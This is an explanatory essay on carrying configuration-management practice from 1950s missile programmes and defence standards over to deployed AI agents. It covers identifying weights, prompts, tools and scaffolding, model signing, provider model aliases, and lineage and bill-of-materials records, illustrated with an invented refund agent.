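# Configuration management for AI systems: weights, prompts, tools and scaffolding

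## Configuration management and the parts of a deployed AI system

Configuration management is the engineering discipline of knowing exactly what a product consists of, who approved each change to it, and whether the item in use matches its record and its specification. The US Air Force and its contractors developed it while building ballistic missiles in the late 1950s. Space agencies, defence suppliers and software companies have since used versions of it.

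A deployed AI system, such as a customer-service agent built on a large language model, is a newer subject for configuration management. It too consists of parts that change, and when it does something wrong, somebody has to work out which version of each part was running. Whether a method designed for missiles can help with that depends on what the method requires, which is much more than version numbers.

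### Missiles that did not match their drawings

Configuration management began as a way to fix problems in a rushed missile programme. In the mid-1950s General Bernard Schriever ran the Air Force's effort to build intercontinental missiles under a policy he called concurrency, in which research and development ran alongside testing and manufacture. Much of the speed came from informality. Johnson's history *The Secret of Apollo* describes how engineers at Ramo-Wooldridge, the firm that gave the programme its technical direction, preferred talking a contractor into a design change to issuing a binding directive, so many changes were never recorded in the contracts. When procurement officers compared the official directives with what the contractors were doing, they found numerous mismatches and large cost overruns. A committee that investigated in 1956 found almost everyone "more interested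 in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations".

Atlas, the first of the missiles, failed about half the time in the late 1950s. In October 1960 the command that was supposed to operate it complained of "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. According to Johnson's *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002), engineers traced a number of the test failures to differences between the missile on the launch pad and its drawings. Launch crews, contractors and the Air Force itself had made hurried fixes without recording them.

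Air Force officers and engineers at Space Technology Laboratories, Ramo-Wooldridge's successor on the programme, responded with a reporting procedure they called configuration control, which tied every design change to the corresponding hardware change. They drew on Boeing's aircraft work, which already included a numbering system for each deliverable item, a process for handling changes, an integrated set of records, and a board on which every affected department reviewed proposed changes. The Air Force set up the procedure on Minuteman, its solid-fuel missile, in autumn 1959, extended it to its other missiles soon afterwards, and issued general regulations in 1962.

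Johnson illustrates the need for a board with a power engineer who has to raise a supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that draws on the supply then has to change too, and the people responsible for those components need to know. Managers on Minuteman then noticed that they could use the same paperwork to collect cost estimates, and they rejected any proposed change that came without an estimate of its cost and delay. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who directed Minuteman, promoted the idea vigorously and later took configuration control to the Apollo programme. NASA (2013) counts it among the "helpful Air Force Systems Command methods" he brought with him.

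Minuteman came in on time and on budget, and the older missiles, converted to satellite launchers, exceeded 90 per cent reliability from the mid-1960s. Johnson gives configuration management much of the credit. But testing and inspection became stricter in the same years, and solid fuel spared Minuteman the leaks and turbine failures that had plagued Atlas, so we can't isolate the procedure's contribution from those figures. There is firmer evidence that undocumented changes caused some of the failures and that the procedure directly addressed that cause. It was also expensive and went against the instincts of people in a hurry, though by 1962 one Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis, had concluded that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

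### Five functions and their vocabulary

SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), cited as EIA-649C, is the fullest current statement of the discipline. SAE, an engineering standards body, intends it to cover any product, whether "a facility, software, an airplane or a machine screw", and to scale with the product's complexity and use. The standard divides the work into five functions. A companion document, SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, lists them as planning and management, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. The Department of Defense's handbook *MIL-HDBK-61A* (2001) is the most convenient source for short definitions of the terms used in these functions. The department kept those definitions consistent with the version of EIA-649 current at the time.

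Planning settles who takes part and what each person is responsible for and has authority over. The other four functions depend on it, since a rule that "the owner approves changes" cannot be applied until someone has named the owner.

Identification means choosing which parts to control and how to label and describe them. A configuration item is hardware, software, or a combination of the two that serves an end use and is designated for separate control. A baseline is an approved description of the product at a point in time, used as the reference for later changes. The handbook distinguishes baselines for what the system must do, how those requirements are divided among its configuration items, and the detailed design of the product.

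Deciding how finely to divide a product into configuration items is difficult. Bashaw and Gardella (1967), in *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect*, described a programme at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division that had treated every "black box" of equipment as a separate item, for a total of 115. Each item needed a specification that staff had to review, correct and approve, and most also required two design reviews and a formal inspection of the first article. The small project office struggled with the paperwork. It partly solved the problem by grouping several boxes into a "design package" and controlling the package as a unit. Bashaw and Gardella warned that having too few items makes each review unwieldy, while having too many makes testing confused and redundant.

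By 1967 they were also dealing with systems that never reached a final form and kept growing by new segments. They split the specification for such a system into volumes, with a separate one for each segment, so that the Air Force could contract for a single segment without contracting for the whole system.

Change management involves evaluating a proposed change, deciding whether to make it, implementing it if approved and checking that it went in. The change board, which the standards call a configuration control board, is the group of technical and administrative representatives who consider proposals to alter a baseline. The handbook defines the board's role as recommending approval or disapproval, though the directive that follows records the board's decision.

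Status accounting means recording which versions exist, which are approved and where each is in use, and making that information available. In the 1960s, the Air Force wanted a document for each system that showed its configuration at every location and listed at least the specification number, official name, quantity and top drawing number of each item. According to Bashaw and Gardella, contractors could get the accounting programs for the IBM 7080 and 1410 computers free of charge.

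The final function, verification and audit, involves two checks. In a physical configuration audit, examiners compare the item as built with its technical documentation. In a functional configuration audit, they look for evidence that the item has achieved the performance its specification requires. A missile can pass either audit and fail the other, because it may match its drawings but fall short of the target, or perform as specified but contain a valve that appears in no drawing.

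### What force the standards have

None of the main standards is binding on its own. EIA-649C, first issued in 1998 and last revised in February 2019, becomes binding through a contract. A buyer can ask a supplier for a configuration management plan consistent with the standard's principles, approve it, and write it into the contract, or can use the same principles to write its own requirements document. The defence companion is meant to make this easier, as is SAE International's *Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space*, which supplies "shall" statements for buyers to adapt and put into agreements. SAE advises buyers to select from the defence document rather than put all of it in a contract.

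The American military used to write its own configuration management requirements. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management* (1992), or MIL-STD-973, combined rules from several documents, and it too applied only as far as a contract specified. By the time the department cancelled it on 30 September 2000, procurement reforms had moved the government from imposing its own standards to asking contractors how they would apply theirs. The department adopted EIA-649 as its guide to configuration management principles.

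Only the handbook remains on the government's side. The foreword to the 2001 edition, the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), says that if an official cites the handbook as a requirement, "the contractor does not have to comply". Its replacement, MIL-HDBK-61B, *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), is also for guidance only, and no one can cite it as a requirement. The Defense Standardization Program Journal (2021) described the project behind that edition as a transfer of ownership from the government to an international industry committee.

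ISO 10007:2017, the international counterpart, is also guidance. It is the third edition of a document first published in 1995. Organisations use it to help meet the identification and traceability requirements of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

The engineering association IEEE (2012) wrote IEEE 828-2012 to set minimum requirements for configuration management in systems and software. It covers software builds and releases, which makes it the closest of the four standards to an AI company's daily work. Since 30 March 2023 IEEE has listed it as "inactive-reserved", an administrative label for any standard that has gone ten years without a revision process. Standards that a balloting group has voted out get a different label, "inactive-withdrawn". IEEE has authorised a project, P828, to write a new edition, but software teams that follow 828 today are still using the 2012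 text.

These four documents place no requirements on an AI developer until a customer writes them into an agreement or the developer chooses to adopt them.

### A refund agent and its nine parts

An invented but ordinary example shows what configuration management would control. A retailer runs an AI agent that handles refund requests by chat. An outside provider hosts the language model, which the retailer's software reaches over the internet. The retailer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the customer's messages, and has connected three tools, one each for looking up orders, searching the returns policy, and issuing refunds. The policy search uses an index of the retailer's policy pages. A memory file holds the agent's own notes on earlier cases. A loop program assembles the text for the model, sends it, runs any tool the model calls, returns the result,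 and repeats until the model replies to the customer.

On 9 April a customer asks for her money back on a kettle, twenty days after delivery. The policy allows refunds within thirty days, but the agent refuses.

Any of nine parts could be behind the refusal.

| Part | What it is | A change that could lead to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that define the model | The provider moves the model's name to a newer version, which reads policy wording more strictly |
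| Sampling settings | Values that govern how the software picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities | A looser setting lets an unlikely answer through |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on the provider's machines | An update alters the rounding in a calculation and tips a close choice between two words |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's messages | A manager adds a line about being firm with late returns |
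| Tool descriptions | Text that tells the model what each tool does and how to call it | New wording leads the model to ask for the purchase date instead of the delivery date |
| Tool code | The program that runs when the model calls a tool | The order lookup starts returning the wrong date |
| Retrieval index | The searchable store of documents behind the policy search | An old page with a fourteen-day limit finds its way back in |
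| Memory | Notes the agent keeps from one conversation to the next | A note about one unusual case reads like a general rule |
| Scaffolding | The loop program around the model | A length limit cuts the policy off before the relevant paragraph |

The provider controls the weights and the serving software, and can change either without touching anything the retailer owns. The retailer controls most of the other parts, but probably not in one department, and the people who edit policy pages may never have met the people who maintain the loop program. The agent itself writes the memory file as it works.

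The parts also interact, much as the components on Johnson's power supply did. A prompt that the retailer tuned for one version of the model may work differently on the next, even if nobody edits it.

Only three of the nine parts (the serving software, the tool code and the scaffolding) are computer programs in the ordinary sense. The others are learned numbers, settings, stored documents and passages of plain English. MIL-HDBK-61A defines software as "computer programs and computer databases", which is a poor fit for a file of weights or a paragraph of instructions. ISO 10007 defines a configuration item more broadly, as an "entity within a configuration that satisfies an end use function", and a system prompt easily qualifies. In any case, people decide what to designate as a configuration item, and nothing in either text prevents a retailer from designating a paragraph of instructions.

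### Four things "traceable" can mean

Missile engineers used tracing in at least two ways. They traced a design to its requirements by breaking each broad requirement into more detailed ones until every component corresponded to a requirement. They also traced physical parts from the factory through to flight. For AI systems, the term has to cover still more, and four of its meanings are worth distinguishing.

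Calling the refund agent traceable may mean any of four things. The first is that the retailer can identify the configuration, meaning the version of each of the nine parts in use when the agent answered the customer. The second is that the retailer can name the person or board who approved each of those versions for service. A third, more demanding meaning is that engineers can run the same configuration on the same conversation and get the same refusal. The fourth is that the retailer can explain why that configuration refused that customer, by identifying the passage, note or tendency of the model that made the difference.

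Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The retailer could have a complete and accurate list of versions but be unable to rerun the system because the provider has since retired the model. Engineers could replay the refusal repeatedly without learning its cause. Or they could trace it to an out-of-date policy page and still not know who put the page there.

In the missile programmes too, engineers used configuration records to identify what had been on the launch pad. To find out why it had blown up, they used telemetry, the sensor readings that the rocket radioed to the ground in flight. An AI agent's closest equivalent to telemetry is a run record, which stores the versions, inputs, tool results and outputs of one execution.

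Configuration management, as the standards define it, is concerned with naming, approval and the evidence for that approval. Good records make reproduction and explanation easier to attempt because they identify what to rerun or study, but neither is one of the five functions.

### The argument for carrying the discipline over

The case for applying configuration management to AI systems has four premises, which correspond to identification, change management with status accounting, the physical audit and the functional audit.

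1. The operator has identified every part that shapes the system's behaviour and has given each one a version.
2. Someone with the authority to do so has approved every change to those parts, and a record shows each approval.
3. The running system matches the record.
4. Tests show that the system, in that configuration, meets its specification.

The system is therefore traceable, meaning that for any output the operator can identify which configuration produced it, who approved that configuration and what evidence supported the approval.

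In the case of the customer with the kettle, the retailer could then name the nine versions behind the refusal she received, the people who approved them, and the test results those people had at the time.

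## Identifying weights, prompts, tools and scaffolding

Before the retailer can name the nine versions behind the refusal, someone has to decide to track those nine parts, name each one, and change the name when the part changes in a way that matters. The first premise depends on this work. The Department of Defense, in its 2001 handbook, treats identification as a precondition for the rest of configuration management, because without it nobody can control changes to a part, keep accurate records of it or audit it.

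### Choosing what to control

There is no formula for selecting configuration items. The Department of Defense offers a checklist of sixteen questions and suggests considering any part with mostly "yes" answers, though a single overriding "yes" may be enough. The questions include whether a failure would be expensive, whether the part is hardware or software, whether it relies on unproven technology, whether someone can test it independently, and whether anyone will need a record of its exact configuration. The department also advises keeping the number of items small.

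The refund agent's system prompt easily qualifies as a configuration item. A bad line in it can cost the retailer money, engineers can test it while holding the other parts fixed, and after the kettle complaint somebody will want the exact wording. The tool descriptions qualify for much the same reasons. Since the loop program sends the prompt and tool descriptions to the model together, the retailer might control them as one item, like the "design package" of grouped boxes that Bashaw and Gardella described.

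The department's advice on bought-in parts is harder to apply. The department suggests not designating off-the-shelf items that a private company developed, unless the government has paid to modify them. That is reasonable for a circuit breaker that a manufacturer sells unchanged for years. A hosted language model is also off the shelf, but the retailer has good reason to designate it because it has more influence than any other part of the agent over what customers are told.

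A rule of thumb from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, would exclude weights for a different reason. Its *Business Rules for Configuration Management* advises project teams to treat anything a human produced as a configuration item and generally to leave out the output of automated processes. A source file counts, but the object file compiled from it and the contents of a database do not. Training is an automated process, so the rule would leave out the weights. It would also leave out the retrieval index, which a program builds from the policy pages, and the notes that the agent writes for itself.

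Controlling the source code is enough for object files because a compiler can rebuild them from it in minutes. Training a large model takes weeks on thousands of chips, and a second run with the same code and data would almost certainly produce different weights, so keeping the training code is no substitute for keeping the weights.

CMS gives a better test on the same page, which is whether a team can reproduce the configuration quickly and accurately from the baselined information alone. The refund agent fails that test if nobody has baselined its weights. CMS wrote both the human-authorship rule and the reproducibility test for ordinary government software, but hedged the rule with "generally", so the test should take precedence where they conflict. NASA's software handbook already extends configuration management to the tools, data and components that a project produces. The human-authorship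 rule also gives odd results now that language models write so much text and code. It would exclude a system prompt that a model drafted but include the same words if a person had typed them.

### When a changed part needs a new name

Under the Department of Defense's rule, a contractor has to change a part's number when a new version is no longer interchangeable with the old one. Two items are interchangeable if they perform equivalently and someone can swap them without hand-picking a unit that fits or altering the items or adjoining parts, apart from adjustment. Widening a valve's thread therefore requires a new part number, but repainting the valve does not. NASA uses a similar test to sort changes by importance, and classes a change as minor if it does not affect interchangeability.

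The department also recognises substitutes, which can replace another item only under specified conditions or in particular applications. For example, on 17 September 2026 Google replaced the May version of Antigravity, an agent it offers to developers, with one that had different built-in tools. The tool `write_file` became `write_to_file`, and the agent began editing files by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Developers who ran the agent on Google's machines and read only its output had to change one name in their requests, while those who ran the tools on their own machines had to adapt their code. The new version was therefore a substitute for the old one only in some applications. Google gave it a new identifier, as the department's rule would require.

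For software, the department asks for a name and a version identifier, which the developer embeds in the source code. The program can typically display both on command. A language model can't reliably report its own version number, because it generates an answer from its training and prompt instead of looking up a stored identifier.

A bigger problem is that people usually cannot tell whether two versions of a prompt are interchangeable just by reading them, the way an engineer can compare valves by measuring their threads. For example, nobody can be sure from reading two versions of a refund prompt that they will lead to the same decisions. The safest practice is therefore to give every change, however trivial it looks, a new identifier and to use tests to decide which versions are interchangeable. New identifiers for text and code take almost no effort to create. CMS's *Configuration Management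 Processes* notes that a commit in Git, the version-control program most software teams use, already records a fixed collection of files at one point in time, although only some commits are suitable as baselines.

### Hashes and signed models

Git and most similar tools identify content by its cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function for model files, produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes those digits to ef537f25.

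The same file always gives the same hash. There are 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. Deliberately producing a matching pair would take roughly 2^128 attempts by the best general method, far more than any computer could make. A hash doesn't show how much a file has changed, since deleting a comma changes the hash as completely as rewriting the whole file.

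A hash by itself also doesn't show who produced a file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models in April 2025 and published its signature format that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. These include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which divides text into the units that the model processes.
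2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

Altering the weights changes their hash. If an attacker then updates the hash in the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches the manifest, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one. Publishers can sign with their own keys, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a public collection, selects it for an application,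 or uses it as an input for another model.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how a user downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a check, which ends with "Verification succeeded" if the model passes. In NVIDIA's instructions, the certificate comes from the catalogue's own servers, so an intruder who controlled them could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful user would therefore get the certificate by another route or keep an earlier copy.

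A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. That rules out tampering in transit and accidental mix-ups, which are common enough to make the check worthwhile. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model. NVIDIA's example of a signed entry is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature would still be valid if someone had tampered with the training data months earlier. An outdated version with a known fault also passes the check, since its files haven't changed.

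Maruseac and colleagues plan to add information on training data, model version and hardware to the signature, which would make it closer to a record of the model's lineage. In June 2025 the format had a section for this information, but support for it had not yet been added.

The refund agent's retailer faces a more basic difficulty: it never receives the model's files, so it has nothing to hash.

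### Where the name and the part come apart

Even an operator with all the files on its own machines will meet cases in which the obvious identifier is misleading.

Weights are often stored as 16-bit numbers. To save memory, engineers may round them to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantisation. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The hashes of the weight files change, and the model's behaviour usually changes a little too. Even if people keep using the same name, the interchangeability rule requires a separate identifier for the rounded version until tests show that it performs equivalently. A test of general ability could easily miss a difference that appears only in late-return cases.

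An accurate record of a model's weights needs the precision setting as well as the file's hash. Serving software can round the weights while loading them, so the machine may calculate with different numbers even though the file on disk and its hash are unchanged.

The same weights can also run with a different chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and it is often stored in a small file beside the weights. Editing it changes the model's input in every conversation but leaves the weights and their hash unchanged. A faulty template might run the retailer's instructions into the customer's message. OpenSSF's format will reveal the edit if the template is among the signed files, which is a good reason to sign the whole folder. It won't reveal the change if the operator starts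 the serving software with a setting that selects another template. A different template creates a new package of weights and template, even though the weights are still the same item.

Tool descriptions cause confusion because programmers are used to treating descriptions as harmless. Suppose someone rewords the description of the order-lookup tool from "finds the delivery date" to "finds the date of an order". The tool's code and version number stay the same, and every conventional program that calls it works as before. But the model reads the description to decide what to request, so the new wording alone could lead to the kettle refusal. Some agent frameworks generate the description from a comment in the source code, so a programmer can change the agent's behaviour while tidying up comments.

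The Department of Defense handbook counts documents that define an interface as part of the baseline when the specifications refer to them. A tool description fits this category because it is the interface between the model and the tool. It should have its own hash, computed from the exact text that the loop program sends. This is straightforward for the retailer's three fixed tools, but not for agents that discover tools during a run.

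In the last case, the operator's files don't change. Suppose the loop program requests the model by an alias, and the provider points the alias at a new snapshot. The agent now runs on different weights, even though the name in the retailer's settings is the same and every hash the retailer has recorded still matches. In hardware terms, the supplier has shipped a different part under the old number, which the interchangeability rule is meant to prevent.

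### Snapshots and aliases at three providers

How serious this is depends on what providers promise about their model names. A date in the name used to be a useful clue that it referred to a fixed snapshot. For models before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and offered a shorter alias without one. In October 2025, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release and recommended the dated names for products in use.

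A buyer can no longer tell an alias from a fixed snapshot by checking whether the model name includes a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, although the two names have the same form. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and to release any new version under a new ID.

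Anthropic commits to keeping the weights fixed under a given model ID, but explicitly makes no such commitment for the serving software. The request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content) can all change while the ID stays the same, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. If a customer notices unexpected differences under a previously stable ID, Anthropic suggests that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

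An alias can also refer to different models at the same time. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the short name `opus` has stood for Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. Older versions of Claude Code may resolve it differently.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Other names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced the alias `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and updated it in June, August and October, each time recommending other models for products in use. The alias `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

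An entry for 25 September is more troubling for anyone relying on fixed model names. OpenAI corrected a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, encoded images. It announced no new model names but advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that judges photographs of damaged kettles could therefore behave differently on the 24th and the 26th under the same model name. The advice to rerun evaluations implies that OpenAI couldn't be sure the two versions were interchangeable.

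Customers have had trouble finding out which snapshots OpenAI's model aliases point to. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer on its forum asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to a particular snapshot. The reply was a table of aliases and their current targets, without the dates they changed. In another post, *More detailed information about models*, a user complained that the service's own list of models did not link aliases to snapshots.

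Google goes furthest in redirecting names. Users should expect aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest` to change, and Google moved that one in January and again in May 2026. But on 8 October it also began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which had been on general release for only eight weeks, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. According to an earlier copy of the changelog, Google had also redirected a dated name in 2025. It released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April, pointed that name at a newer preview in May, and redirected it to the stable release in June.

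Redirection keeps customers' products running, which is presumably why Google does it, but an error message would be better for traceability. If a retailer's requests failed, it would know immediately that the old model was gone and would have to choose a replacement. With redirection, it may not find out until months later, from the changelog or a complaint.

### A manifest for the refund agent

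The retailer can still record what it knows. The manifest below covers the nine parts as they stood when the agent refused the refund on 9 April. The names and hashes are invented, and each hash is shortened to its first eight digits.

| Part | Entry | Can the retailer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `provider-model-3`, listed as a snapshot | No; the provider holds the files |
| Sampling settings | Provider's defaults | No |
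| Serving software | No version published; time of request recorded | No |
| System prompt | `refund-prompt-14`, hash 7c1f09ab | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | `refund-tools-text-6`, hash e20b64d1 | Yes |
| Tool code | Commit 5e20d7c3 | Yes, for code on its own machines |
| Retrieval index | `policy-index-0408`, hash 91ad3f70 | Yes for the file; perhaps not for the model that built it |
| Memory | Hash 0b66c8e2, taken as the conversation began | Yes, if the loop program saved a copy |
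| Scaffolding | Commit a91b3f42, with library versions | Yes |

The manifest is much shorter than a bill of materials, which would also give the origin of each part. The retailer can hash the manifest to get a single identifier for the whole configuration, and store that with every conversation. But the first three entries contain only what the provider has told the retailer, or nothing. If the provider changes the serving software without telling the retailer, the manifest and its hash will stay the same.

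Until recently, the retailer could have verified its entry for sampling settings, at least as a record of what it had requested. Providers are now taking control of these settings from customers. OpenAI does not accept custom values for the two main ones, temperature and top_p, on GPT-6 Astra, and Google deprecated its equivalents in July 2026.

A record of scaffolding can also change meaning when a supplier changes a default. OpenAI offers a ready-made loop program through its Agents API. On 30 October it changed the default for compaction, the step that condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, so that it runs in the background unless the customer turns that off. A retailer using the service would have had to specify the setting to keep the old behaviour. If the retailer had recorded only "default settings", that entry would have described a different configuration from that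 day on.

The list of nine may also be too short. The retrieval index depends on an embedding model, which converts each passage into numbers so that a search program can compare passages by meaning. That model has its own weights and, if another company hosts it, its own alias problem. The safety classifiers that Anthropic mentions also affect what the customer sees, and the retailer can't list their versions without the provider's help. An operator can identify every part it holds and add others as it learns of them, but it can't establish from its own records that the list is complete.

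Running a model with downloadable weights would let the retailer check the first three entries, but it would have to buy or rent the machines and maintain the software. Otherwise, it can buy the model the way the Department of Defense buys much of its equipment, by controlling the specified performance and critical interfaces and leaving the design to the supplier. The retailer would then record the model's name, the format of its requests and replies, and the tests it passed. However, the Department's suppliers must still issue a new part number when a changed part is no longer interchangeable, whereas Anthropic expressly excludes the serving software from what its model IDs fix.

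## Lineage records and bills of materials

The manifest for 9 April was easy to write because the example supplied every entry. In practice, the complaint about the kettle might not reach an engineer until June, after the retailer had changed the prompt twice and rebuilt its policy index several times. The engineer would need a surviving record of what was running in April. The retailer may well have several kinds of record that look suitable, but most of them contain other information.

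### Four records of one agent

Lineage is the record of what went into an item. The lineage of `policy-index-0408` would list the policy pages the indexing program read on 8 April and the embedding model that converted them into numbers. A bill of materials is an inventory of a whole system. For release 31 of the agent, it might list the prompt, the three tools, the loop program and every software library they depend on. Status accounting would show that a manager approved `refund-prompt-14` on 2 April and that it went live for all customers the next day. The run record of the kettle conversation would contain the customer's messages, the delivery date the order lookup returned, and the refusal.

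An engineer who wants to know which configuration handled a particular refund on 9 April needs the run record. The record identifies the configuration if the loop program saved the version of each part, or the hash of the manifest, along with the conversation. A transcript alone would show what the agent told the customer but not which prompt it was running on.

Status accounting can sometimes make up for a poor run record. If a single configuration was live all day, the date is enough to identify it. But if the retailer was trying out `refund-prompt-15` on one conversation in ten, the status record would leave two candidates. A record that showed only the current state would be no help, because by June it would list June's versions. Nobody can inspect an agent's April configuration once someone has replaced it, so the status record has to keep every past entry with its dates.

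The bill of materials describes release 31 but doesn't show which release answered the customer. Lineage is even less relevant to that question. If the run record shows that the agent retrieved a page with a fourteen-day limit, though, the engineer will next want the lineage of the index, which would show where that page came from.

The run record is usually incomplete too, because it doesn't include who approved the prompt. To identify both the configuration and its approver, the retailer needs a run record and a status record that use the same identifiers. The simplest way to link them is to store the manifest's hash in both.

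People use "provenance" and "lineage" loosely. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of an item, and "lineage" for the links between successive versions, execution traces and anything derived from them. A buyer who sees "lineage" in a product description should check which of these the product stores.

### What the usual tools keep

Teams that train their own models usually log the work with an experiment tracker. MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, stores each training run's settings, the resulting model's scores, and output files such as the weights. Its model registry gives finished models numbered versions. For datasets too large for Git, teams can use a program such as DVC (Data Version Control), which stores the data elsewhere and puts a small file containing the data's hash in the Git repository. With both tools, a team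 can show that version 7 of a model came from a particular run on a particular dataset. Such lineage records are only as reliable as the people and programs that write them. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) note in *TAIBOM* that neither tool enforces verification across the whole development process.

Developers often publish finished models on Hugging Face, which keeps each model in its own version-controlled repository. Every upload creates a commit with its own hash. According to the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from the CycloneDX project of the software-security foundation OWASP, a model's version on such a site may be a commit hash, a tag or a branch. Only the commit hash is certain to stay fixed. A branch moves whenever someone adds a commit to it, so an operator who records the version as `main` has the same problem as a customer who records a provider's alias.

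The retailer running the refund agent trains no models, so prompt registries and tracing platforms are more useful to it. A prompt registry stores each revision of a prompt under its own number and typically lets the team attach a label, such as "production", to the revision in use. The loop program fetches the revision with that label, so an employee can switch revisions by moving the label. The label is an alias that the retailer controls. To answer a question about April, the retailer also needs a record of when employees moved the label.

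For each execution, a tracing platform records in order the text sent to the model, the tools it called, the results and the reply. Langfuse, an open-source product, combines tracing with a prompt registry and lets developers link a prompt revision to its traces, test datasets and evaluation results. A retailer using that feature could see from the trace which prompt the customer's conversation used. It would still have to write code to attach the version of the policy index, the hash of the memory file and the commit of each tool.

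### Prompt versions in five products and a baseline in none

In August 2026, Quessadda-Vial of the consultancy PwC compared five such platforms on nineteen capabilities. The table below shows the capabilities that matter most for traceability.

| Capability | LangSmith | Langfuse | Helicone | Braintrust | PromptLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt versioning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt deployment or labels | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
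| Execution tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment state | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Runtime replay | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Configuration dependency model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Immutable configuration baseline | No | No | No | No | No |

All five platforms therefore produce run records and can identify the system prompt, one of the retailer's nine parts. Three fully support recording what is deployed. None has a fixed, approved set of versions for the whole agent.

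The lack of a baseline matters most when something goes wrong. If complaints rise after the retailer introduces `refund-prompt-14`, an employee can restore `refund-prompt-13` in seconds. But the tool descriptions may also have changed, so the restored agent would be an untested combination that may never have run before. With a baseline, the employee could restore all the components together.

The comparison is one author's judgement, and its design favours the conclusion. All five products score "no" on eight capabilities, which closely match the features of the configuration model that Quessadda-Vial goes on to propose. A "no" means only that the product does not provide the capability as a "first-class" feature, so the comparison is better evidence of what the companies have chosen to build than of what their customers can achieve. For example, a team that keeps its prompt, tool descriptions,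 tool code and loop program in one Git repository has an unchangeable snapshot of those parts in every commit. It can attach the commit's hash to each trace and get much of the benefit with any of the five products. That arrangement leaves out the hosted model, the policy index and the memory file, and it doesn't record who approved the set.

### Two formats for bills of materials

A software bill of materials is "a list of ingredients that make up software applications and systems", according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from thirteen other countries. Security teams are the main users. When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, a company with good bills can search them to find which of its products contain that library. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute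 for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) say the two most common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both formats now cover AI.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides version 3.0 of its format into profiles, with one for AI systems and models and another for datasets. The fields in *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* include the model's type, known limitations and energy consumption, and free-text notes on how the developer trained it and how people should apply it. All of these are optional. The AI profile's own conformance rule, set out for version 3.0.1 on SPDX's *AI* page, requires two relationships for each AI package, one giving the licence that the supplier declared and the other the licence that the bill's author concluded applies. A bill can therefore satisfy that rule with almost no information about the model except its licence.

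None of those fields is for a prompt. The retailer could list its prompt file as an ordinary file with a checksum, which would identify the exact text. But a program searching the bill of materials would have no standard way to tell that the file contains instructions for the model rather than, say, a help page.

SPDX (2026) put out a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing on 26 January, and this version may suit the retailer's hosted model better. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new profile for cloud services, where bills that list packages are insufficient. The profile covers details such as subscription terms and deployment settings. Bennet, who co-chairs SPDX's AI and dataset group, listed the security of AI agents among the work planned for the next release candidate.

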